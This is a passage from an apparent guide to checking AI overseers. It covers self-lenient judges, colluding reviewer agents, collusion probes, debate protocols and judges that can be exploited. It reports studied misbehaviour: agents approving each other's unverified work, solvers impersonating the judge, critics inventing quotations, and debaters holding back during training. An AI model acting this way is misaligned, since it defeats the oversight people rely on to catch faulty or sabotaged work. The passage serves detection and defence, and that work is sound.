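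Another experiment used code in which the model had followed an unsafe instruction that the researchers had hidden in the files. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve this code when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new session, but 0 in the session where it had sent the document. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

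A fixed test set would usually miss this leniency. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same two conversational formats, its discrimination stayed at 0.99. The leniency was strongest towards work the model had actually produced, and on coding tasks it often vanished when the work came from another model. If the company tested its agent on bugs that engineers had planted, the agent would look far more reliable than it was.

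The company should therefore use the agent's own recent changes. It can ask the agent to judge each one twice, once at the end of the session and once in a new session, and have engineers check the changes where the verdicts differ. If the agent is more lenient within the session, the company can move the review into a new one. That takes more computation, because the software can't reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

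Telling a model that it had written something had little effect in these experiments. Average scores under different statements of authorship were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did find an effect from labels. They had ten models choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a pool of 200, then judge the sets for qualities such as coherence. Each judge rated 40 pairs of sets matched for quality, with one set in each pair chosen by the judge and the other by another model. Judges scored sets labeled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

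These results differ less than they appear to, because 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7 and half a point is 5% of a ten-point range. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Labels seem to have a small effect that varies with the task, and the conversational setting can have a much larger one.

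A small average shift in scores still matters if many cases are near the flagging threshold. If the reviewer flags every change with a suspicion score of 6 or more, lowering all scores by one point lets through the changes that had scored between 6 and 7, which might contain two bugs or twenty. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of one point, the company would need about 43 pairs to detect a shift of 0.43 points, and about 200 to detect a shift of 0.2.

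Authorship tests can also mislead if they use the wrong comparison. Researchers have often measured a judge's preference for its own work by counting how often it picks its own answer over a better one. But a judge that gave a wrong answer probably found the question hard, and may be guessing when it compares answers too. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how much less often the judge chose it. On a reading test, the model Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Across the earlier experiments they reproduced, the judges' uncertainty accounted on average for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

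### Whether to show the overseer the agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning is among the most useful things an overseer can read, but it is also the agent's own account of its conduct. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only the reasoning text in 800 transcripts, keeping the agents' actions and their results the same, and found that nine judges wrongly passed failed tasks more often.

More context can therefore make an overseer worse. *No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) compared five monitor models using five strategies on two types of task, and found that the agent's reasoning could mislead judges on reward-hacking tasks. Averaged over the models, the best strategy was blind debate, where the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and not the transcript, but the benefit varied widely. GPT-4o's discrimination rose by 0.31 with blind debate, GPT-5 did well by reading transcripts directly,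 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less from any strategy. Blind debate also makes the judge depend on the debaters, and judges in a debate may stop checking the debaters' claims.

Most evidence still favours showing the overseer the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. According to the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that saw everything the model had generated generally did best. The type of misbehaviour may explain much of the conflict between results. METR's monitors, for instance, gained little from seeing the reasoning when the misbehaviour was reward hacking. When the reasoning helps so little, any misleading passages in it are more likely to do net harm.

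The company can settle the question for its own work by running the reviewer on the same planted bugs with and without the agent's reasoning. Suppose it does this with 100 bugs and gets these results.

| | Caught with reasoning | Missed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without reasoning | 62 | 8 |
| Missed without reasoning | 18 | 12 |

The reasoning raises the hit rate from 70% to 80%. With it, the reviewer catches 18 bugs that it would otherwise have missed, but accepts eight that it would otherwise have caught. A split at least this uneven among 26 changed verdicts would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the company would need roughly 200 bugs to be fairly sure of detecting a benefit of this size. The company could also keep both verdicts and flag a change if the reviewer flagged it either time, which would catch 88 of the 100 bugs. That would raise more false alarms, which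 the company would need to measure on acceptable changes.

Engineers should look closely at changes that the reviewer flags when it doesn't see the agent's reasoning but accepts when it does. Sometimes the reasoning contains a fact that justifies accepting the change, such as where another part of the program makes the access check. The new verdict is sound if the reviewer confirmed that fact in the code, but if it only repeated the agent's claim, the reasoning has swayed it. Reading an agent's account for a long time may have a similar effect. The Hugging Face inquiry, described in a later section, had to deal with AI analysts that adopted the view of the agents they were studying.

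### When reviewers approve each other's work

An overseer that works with the same agents for months reads their latest message, but it may also remember what it approved before and what happened afterwards. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game to study this, in which two AI agents repeatedly check each other's work. Each agent tests a piece of code and reports whether it contains a bug. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's report only after seeing the complete log of the tests, but the logs are far too long for the channel between them, so the only permitted verdict is "reject". However, the reward depends on whether the partner's work was in fact correct, so accepting is usually rewarded.

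*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) defines pairs as colluding when they accept each other's work anyway, and reports that this happened in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs agreed to it openly in their messages. In others, one agent privately relaxed the rule and the pair came to collude without discussing it.

Cahyono then tested whether the practice lasts. He let pairs of agents from three models play until both agents had accepted in two rounds, saved their histories, and resumed each history several times with one thing changed. There were 45 saved histories and 1,325 runs in total. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

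| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for improper acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner for one agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
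| New partner for one agent, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory wiped for both agents, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the incentive reduced the practice much less than an owner might hope. The audit message telling agents what they had done wrong had a large effect on one model and a modest or uncertain effect on the other two. Wiping both memories ended the practice, but when only one part was deleted, such as the past messages or the agents' private notes, it continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

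The zeros for a new partner are misleading because they count only mutual approvals, and the newcomer always rejected. The agent that kept its memory still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, so replacing its partner had not solved the problem. While the reward continued, newcomers often learned to accept too. Even when the newcomer was a different model, the pair was colluding again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

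"Collusion" is a harsh word for some of this, since the agents couldn't follow the rule they were given and the work they approved was often fine. They could still review, because when Cahyono removed the limit on message length and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The result comes from a single game, and Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded. Still, it suggests that if reviewers keep waiving a rule, their company should first check that they have the time, tools and information to follow it.

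### Signs in the records

The most direct sign is an approval without the evidence the rules require. If the reviewer must open every changed file, its logs will show whether it did so before accepting. This check requires no answer key or theory about the reviewer's motives, and it would have identified every improper acceptance in Cahyono's game.

Reciprocal approval is another sign. Suppose two agents review each other's changes in 200 rounds and each approves 90% of the time. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve in about 162 rounds. If both approve in 178, nearly all their rejections fall in the same rounds. They may be trading approvals, or some rounds may have had harder tasks. Telling coordination from mere correlation is the fundamental difficulty in monitoring, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid,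 2026), a survey that draws on cartel enforcement and public procurement.

A paired test avoids part of this difficulty. The company can have an unfamiliar reviewer judge the same changes as an agent's usual reviewer. Suppose the usual reviewer approves 95% of the changes, the unfamiliar one approves 80%, and they disagree on a fifth of them. About 65 changes would be enough to detect the gap. The usual reviewer might be too lenient, or it might know the code better, so engineers need to check the changes on which the two disagree.

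It is cleaner to compare the reviewer with a copy of itself that has no memory of its past dealings. Both have the same abilities and read the same changes, so any consistent difference between them must come from the memory. This test also catches a reviewer that has become lenient with everybody. The colluders in Cahyono's study mostly stayed lenient with new partners, so a search for favouritism towards one agent could easily have missed them.

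Idowu and colleagues also recommend rotating partners and overseers, and auditing at random times so that agents can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Rotation makes leniency towards particular partners easier to measure, because each reviewer sees work from several agents. Cahyono's results give less reason to expect rotation to stop the leniency while the incentive for it remains.

### What a detector inside the model may be reading

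Colluding agents can write harmless-looking messages, so some researchers look for collusion in the models' internal activations instead. They train a probe, the simple classifier described in the previous section, to tell colluding agents from honest ones. Published probes have separated the two almost perfectly.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) noticed that every colluder in those tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, even if it detected nothing about the agent's decision. They built 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews in which some agents received the instruction but refused to collude. In the code reviews, the colluders tried to get a board to approve a change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check.

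On the committee task, a probe trained in the published way couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers, with a discrimination score of 0.46. The researchers' version of a second published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. A probe trained on examples that included refusers scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. On the code reviews, the same change reduced the score to 0.75. Unfamiliar inputs may explain part of the fall, but the probe also flagged 59% of the attempts in which agents had the instruction and never acted on it.

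The decision whether to collude does seem to leave some trace inside the model. Mohsin and Rahman gave other agents the same instruction but let them choose whether to follow it, then trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. The probe still scored 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers when neither group had received the instruction. It was a weak alarm, catching 45% of collusion attempts when allowed to flag 1% of innocent discussions.

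A probe that responds mostly to instructions can help find a compromised overseer, such as one that has received orders its owner can't see. The better probe also detected agents that had learned to collude in training, with no mention of collusion in any prompt, with a discrimination of 0.995. But its alarm threshold didn't carry over, and it wrongly flagged between 21% and 28% of the comparison runs.

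Before relying on such a probe, a company should test it on agents that received a bad instruction and refused it, and should score it before the outcome is known. A rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option reached 0.99 on successful collusion when it was scored after the committee had voted. The company also needs to reset the probe's threshold using honest examples of its own work, and to have access to the model's activations, which vendors of closed models don't normally provide.

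Even with all of this training, the probe did no better than guessing on the agents in the game by Shi and colleagues, which had learned to approve each other's work without being told to. A simple classifier that counted words in the agents' messages scored 0.89, because the agents openly discussed what they were doing.

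## Checking a debate and its judge

Collusion does even more damage in a debate, because the judge relies on each debater to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose the software company adds a debate for its most important changes. The coding agent argues that its change is safe, a second AI system (the critic) argues that it isn't, and the reviewer judges the debate. The company can still use planted bugs to measure how often the reviewer reaches the right verdict. But if the reviewer's hit rate falls, the cause could now be the reviewer, either debater or the way the company trained them.

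Debate rests on four assumptions. The debaters must oppose each other, so that each gains by exposing the other. A debater must be able to find the flaws in a false argument by an equally skilled opponent. The judge must err rarely, and not in ways a debater could learn to exploit. Training must have reached the intended *equilibrium*, a state in which neither debater could win more often by arguing differently.

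| Assumption | What the company would observe if it failed |
|---|---|
| The debaters oppose each other | The critic says nothing in the debate about a planted bug that it reports when asked on its own |
| An equally skilled opponent can find the flaws | The critic thinks the conclusion is almost certainly false but can't say which step is wrong |
| The judge errs rarely and not systematically | Verdicts move towards the longer or more technical argument, or the debaters' rewards rise while the judge's accuracy on planted cases falls |
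| Training has reached the equilibrium | One debater wins many more debates after extra training against a fixed opponent |

To test the first assumption, the company can show the critic 100 planted bugs twice, once in debates and once in separate sessions where it only has to report problems. If the critic reports 80 in the separate sessions but raises only 60 in the debates, it either is holding back or has too little room to explain itself.

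Rewards seem to matter more than instructions in making debaters oppose each other. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to play both a solver and a critic on hard maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both kinds got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution more often, and after training both attacked and nitpicked in the same way. In preliminary experiments that allowed draws, debate did no better than training with the judge alone. An owner should therefore check that the rewards make one debater lose whatever the other gains.

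### What a safety case for debate would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. At the AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

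1. Training has brought the system close to the equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small during use, because the developer keeps training the system on debates about its current work.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few mistakes.

Under the fourth claim, debate is enough only for work where a few bad actions can't do much damage. The sketch also requires that the agent can't coordinate its mistakes across sessions. Without these limits, a low average error rate could still allow serious harm. Over 100 sessions of equal length, a system that behaved perfectly in 99 and did only harm in the last would have an average error rate of 1%.

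The first claim could fail if the debaters hold back during training, because training can only reinforce arguments that a debater tries. A critic that never used its best objection to a certain kind of sabotage would never be rewarded for it, and so wouldn't learn to use it. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues require an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried.

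One proposed test is to fix the debater that gives the answers and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward doesn't fall much, this is evidence that it wasn't holding back. Suppose the coding agent wins half its debates, and the company then trains only the critic for another month. If the agent still wins 48%, the extra training has added little to the critic's arguments. If the agent wins only 30%, the earlier training stopped short of the equilibrium, either because a debater was holding back or because the training needed more time.

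A steady result is harder to interpret because the critic could hold back in the extra training too. The company can make this less likely by also training a critic based on a different model. Another proposal is to sample many arguments from a trusted model and check whether the best would have scored higher than the debater's. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust exploration guarantee, and that a developer couldn't make a strong safety argument from their sketch with current techniques.

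Two debaters that improve at the same pace will keep winning equally often, so a stable win rate doesn't show that training has finished. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved versions of the solver and critic throughout training and matched them against slightly earlier and later opponents. Later critics did better against the same solver for roughly the first quarter of training, and later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear sign that the two were cycling between strategies. This is good evidence that learning had slowed, but these matches can't reveal a winning strategy that neither debater tried.

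The second claim is hard to support because nobody can check most of the agent's answers directly. The sketch compares a real debate with an imaginary one that follows every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each. A real debate follows only one path through these arguments. The sketch's argument therefore depends on the real debate reaching nearly the same answers as the full one, and on the full one being right most of the time. Arguments with hidden flaws could make the real debate's answers differ from the full debate's, and judges with systematic biases could make the full debate wrong too often.

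### Flaws that neither debater can find

Many proposals for debating hard questions are recursive. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the judge can check what remains. Suppose the first debater falsely claims that 8,051 is prime. If it isn't prime, it must have a factor between 2 and 89, so the debater claims that there is no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. The opponent knows that 83 is a factor and challenges the last claim. The first debater splits that range again, and after a few rounds the judge only has to divide 8,051 by 83, which gives exactly 97, so the opponent wins.

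An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, even if both know it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a much larger number, the product of two secret primes. If each prime has about 300 digits, the debate would go as follows.

Both debaters run a quick mathematical test, which shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The first debater still claims it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To find it, the opponent would have to factor the number, and no publicly known method can do that in a practical amount of time. The opponent can only guess, with a one in ten chance of being right. The first debater then splits the chosen interval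 into ten more. After six rounds, the opponent has about a one in a million chance of having picked the interval with a factor every time. The debate almost always ends with the judge examining a small interval that contains no factor, so the first debater wins with a false claim.

The first debater doesn't need to be more skilled than its opponent or know where the factor is. The judge also can't solve the problem by distrusting arguments of this kind, because if the number were prime, an honest debater could make the same argument and the debate would look the same.

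In this example, the opponent could win by showing the judge the quick test, if the rules allowed it. But the coding agent might divide a large program into 500 parts and claim that each is safe. The opponent could have good reason to suspect a bug somewhere, perhaps because similar programs usually had one, but have no short proof and no idea where to look. Obfuscated arguments like this one have also appeared in earlier experiments on debate.

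The company can look for this by asking the critic how likely the conclusion is to be true, and then how likely each step is. Suppose the critic gives the conclusion almost no chance of being true but gives each of the ten steps a 90% chance. These answers are compatible if exactly one step is wrong and the critic has no idea which.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent can win just by admitting this uncertainty. One debater, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks the argument into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that claim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the estimate. In each round, the prover gains an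 amount proportional to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses that amount if it didn't.

Suppose the estimator gives each of the ten intervals a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't tell which one contains the factor, so it picks one and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the interval has no factor and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it does, so on average it gains nothing (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0). It could gain on average only if it knew something about the factor's location that the estimator didn't, and then the flaw would no longer be hidden from both.

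The protocol also checks that the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. If the estimator gave the whole claim a 5% chance but then called every supporting claim nearly certain, the prover could gain by saying that 5% was too low. The stakes rise with each round, so a dishonest estimator loses more when it is caught than it gained earlier.

The main theorem concerns the prover's average payoff. Let *d* be the depth of the debate and ρ a number that measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts (this ρ is unrelated to the error correlation). An honest prover can earn, on average,

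at least 1 ÷ ρ^(*d*+1) per debate,

whatever the estimator does, provided that it can answer every claim in its own argument and that ρ really does limit the argument's sensitivity. For any prover, there is also an estimator that holds its average payoff to

at most (share of questions answered correctly) ÷ ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η can be made as small as desired by giving the estimator more computing power. Lying therefore lowers the most that a prover can expect to earn against a good estimator.

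This lets the owner judge whether training has worked by looking at the prover's average payoff. If ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, an honest prover can earn at least 1/256, or 0.0039. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can earn at most about 0.0031 against a good estimator. This difference is so small that, if payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 130,000 debates to detect it with the same reliability as in the previous section. A high payoff is also not evidence that training has worked if the estimator is badly trained.

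The *stability* condition is that small errors in the supporting claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the studies that found it effective would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. With a 5% chance of error in each study, the majority could be wrong at most 20% of the time. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof wrong every time.

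If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the prover's answer even when the answer is right. The company would see more false alarms on planted acceptable changes. That is safer than missing bugs, but it could make the protocol useless for some questions. The prover needs only one stable argument for each question, so it can avoid a fragile chain of steps if it has a better one.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium. When ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, both stability and the prover's ability to answer its own claims may fail on at most one question in 25,600. The compute the estimator needs also grows very fast with the number of claims per step. One factor in the bound is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

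The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one requires the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. Buhl and colleagues had this protocol in mind before its publication, and the main theorem in an early preprint contained an error in how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

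### Judges with exploitable habits

Even if the debaters can find all the flaws, the judge has to recognise them. Random errors do limited harm in training. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 20% of debates, honest arguments still win 80% of the time. But if the judge always prefers technical language, the debaters will learn to use it whether or not they are right.

People have such habits too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, by adding jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated references to the first evidence presented. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage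 points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching which side was rewritten would therefore change a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points.

The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. It used only four stories, and of the rewritten debates, the researchers showed people only those that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Only one side used the technique in each debate, but training would teach it to both, and the effects might then partly cancel out. Still, the design is a good way to test any judge for systematic error, because using each technique on the true side in some debates and the false side in others separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

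The company can run this check on its reviewer as a paired-presentation test. If the rewriting changed about 15% of verdicts, about 160 pairs would be enough to detect a net shift of 8.6 percentage points.

During training, it can be obvious from the transcripts that a judge is being exploited. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver against the judge with no critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An owner doesn't need an answer key to track the length of the judge's responses or search for such comments.

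With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver on the correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also held up after the peak. That stability matters more where nobody has the correct answers, because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

Debate can also create a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, and they think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. A critic that wins almost every debate is a warning sign, unless almost all the solutions are wrong. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting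 its responses to 50 words, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues report that a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues had a worse result. The debaters became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the models. Both experiments used mathematics, where an objection is often simple to check. A judge may find it much harder to resist a persuasive but false objection to a research plan.

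### When a critic helps the judge

Debate can also help evaluate finished work, without any training. Results before 2026 were mixed. In some early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the benefit shrank or disappeared when the judge could see everything.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what separates the successes from the failures. A strong model solved programming or logic problems and defended its answers. A critic based on the same model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was correct. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, where the judge hears only the defence. The gains are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show, for a sample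 of correct verdicts, how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
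| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, but remained significant. Giving two Qwen pairings a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same benefit, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit of debate.

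In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge stopped checking the answers and only summarised what the critic had said. Checking fell even further when the judge saw only the opening statements, with gpt-oss-20B checking 16% of the time instead of 67%. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

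Elasky and colleagues rightly call this a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. The two signs appeared together each time, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either one alone would be enough to make debate fail. The successful pairings also used the more capable models, which might explain the results instead.

The debaters' replies to each other made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent objection may therefore be enough to check finished work. Replies were valuable in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, but the results don't conflict, because training had taught the critic in those experiments to bluff.

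### A check before deployment

The company can look for both signs before it relies on a debate:

1. The reviewer judges 200 changes alone, half with planted bugs and half acceptable.
2. The critic judges the same changes alone.
3. The reviewer judges them again in new sessions, this time with the critic's argument.
4. Engineers read a sample of the reviewer's logs from the first and third steps, and count how often it ran a test or traced the code before deciding.
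5. The company repeats the third step with false arguments, some inventing a bug in acceptable code and some defending a real bug.

Suppose the critic is right and the reviewer wrong on 18% of the changes, and the reverse is true on 8%. The critic is then 10 percentage points more accurate, and 200 changes are about enough to detect that. If the critic has no advantage, the company needs a better one or should stop spending money on it. Twenty logs from each step would probably reveal a drop in checking as large as gpt-oss-20B's, from 82% to 31%. Detecting a drop from 67% to 53% would take about 190 logs from each step.

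If the reviewer stops checking, the company could require it to record a test result before reading the critic's argument, and then repeat the check. The third step also matters because a debate might fail for some other reason, and then the reviewer's accuracy wouldn't improve even if both signs were absent.

The fifth step goes beyond what Elasky and colleagues tested. In their successful pairings, the judge's accuracy ended up within three points of the critic's. That is useful if the critic is honest, but an owner who could trust the critic wouldn't need the judge. Giving the reviewer false arguments tests whether it still reaches the right verdict when the critic is wrong. The company should also use bugs that both the critic and the reviewer tend to miss (common-mode errors), because a debate between them can't expose these.

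### Human judges and weaker AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared people with AI judges on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and the judge chose between the statements before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief about the general topic.

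People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When they heard from a single AI consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, or about a hundred in each, so the nine-point gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance.

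The AI judges' results varied by model. These are for judges with no belief planted in their instructions.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were significant. Most of these judges already knew more than half the answers, so they had less room to improve than the people did. When the researchers added a belief to the judges' instructions that was true half the time and false half the time, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. The title is therefore too broad, but the results do show that a company can't assume a debate will help its AI judge because it helped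 people or a different AI judge.

Human judges were right more often when they were confident. Across two of the conditions, 61.3% of their verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75% of the verdicts they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident verdicts made up 27.6% of the total. An owner could accept them and send the rest for further checking, though a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

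Using several judges improved accuracy more for people than for AI systems. When the researchers combined people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No voting method significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the case until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. But in panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

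### Letting the debaters agree

Some researchers have dropped the requirement that debaters oppose each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models, called consultants, look for the point their disagreement depended on. Either could switch to the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the final verdict.

The experiment used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two consultants had first given different answers, one of them correct. Averaged over all combinations of models and datasets, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method, 49.2% with a standard debate, and 19.6% without any help. It was right 57.0% of the time when it read separate arguments from consultants who hadn't seen each other's, so the standard debate did worse than having no interaction between the consultants.

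The judge contributed almost nothing to the result. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and in the cases the researchers analysed, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always trusting the better consultant would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the new method, although an owner wouldn't necessarily know which consultant was better. The method's advantage over debate depended on a weak judge. With one pair of consultants, it did 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about three points worse for stronger ones.

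Jiang and colleagues call it an *agreement trap* when both consultants settle on the wrong answer. They assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both their method and debate. Cooperation may help honest models combine what they know, but a company that suspects its coding agent of hiding bugs can't make that assumption. Before using the method, the company should measure on planted cases how often both consultants settle on the wrong answer.

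## Checking recursive reward modeling and stacked overseers

In recursive reward modeling, each agent helps people judge the next one. Suppose the software company trains three agents this way. The first, a summariser, describes what a code change does. Engineers use its summaries to grade the verdicts of the second agent, the reviewer. They then use the reviewer to train the third agent, which writes code. A mistake by the summariser can therefore affect code that it never reads.

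*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier AI developer using such protocols in production. But less formal stacks carry similar risks, such as when an auditor reads a reviewer's report instead of the code.

### What recursive reward modeling assumes

Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can learn what the user wants accurately enough, and that judging work is easier than doing it. They noted that the second assumption can fail for yes/no questions, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. Asking for an explanation usually helps, because an explanation is easier to check than to produce. The company should therefore require its reviewer to give reasons with each verdict.

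Stacking agents also requires each helper to be well trained and to have a simpler, narrower task than the agent it helps to judge. Together, the helpers must cover everything that matters. If the company has helpers for speed, style and correctness but none for customers' access rights, the next agent may treat access rights in any way that raises its reward. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose a list of things to assess and another look for omissions.

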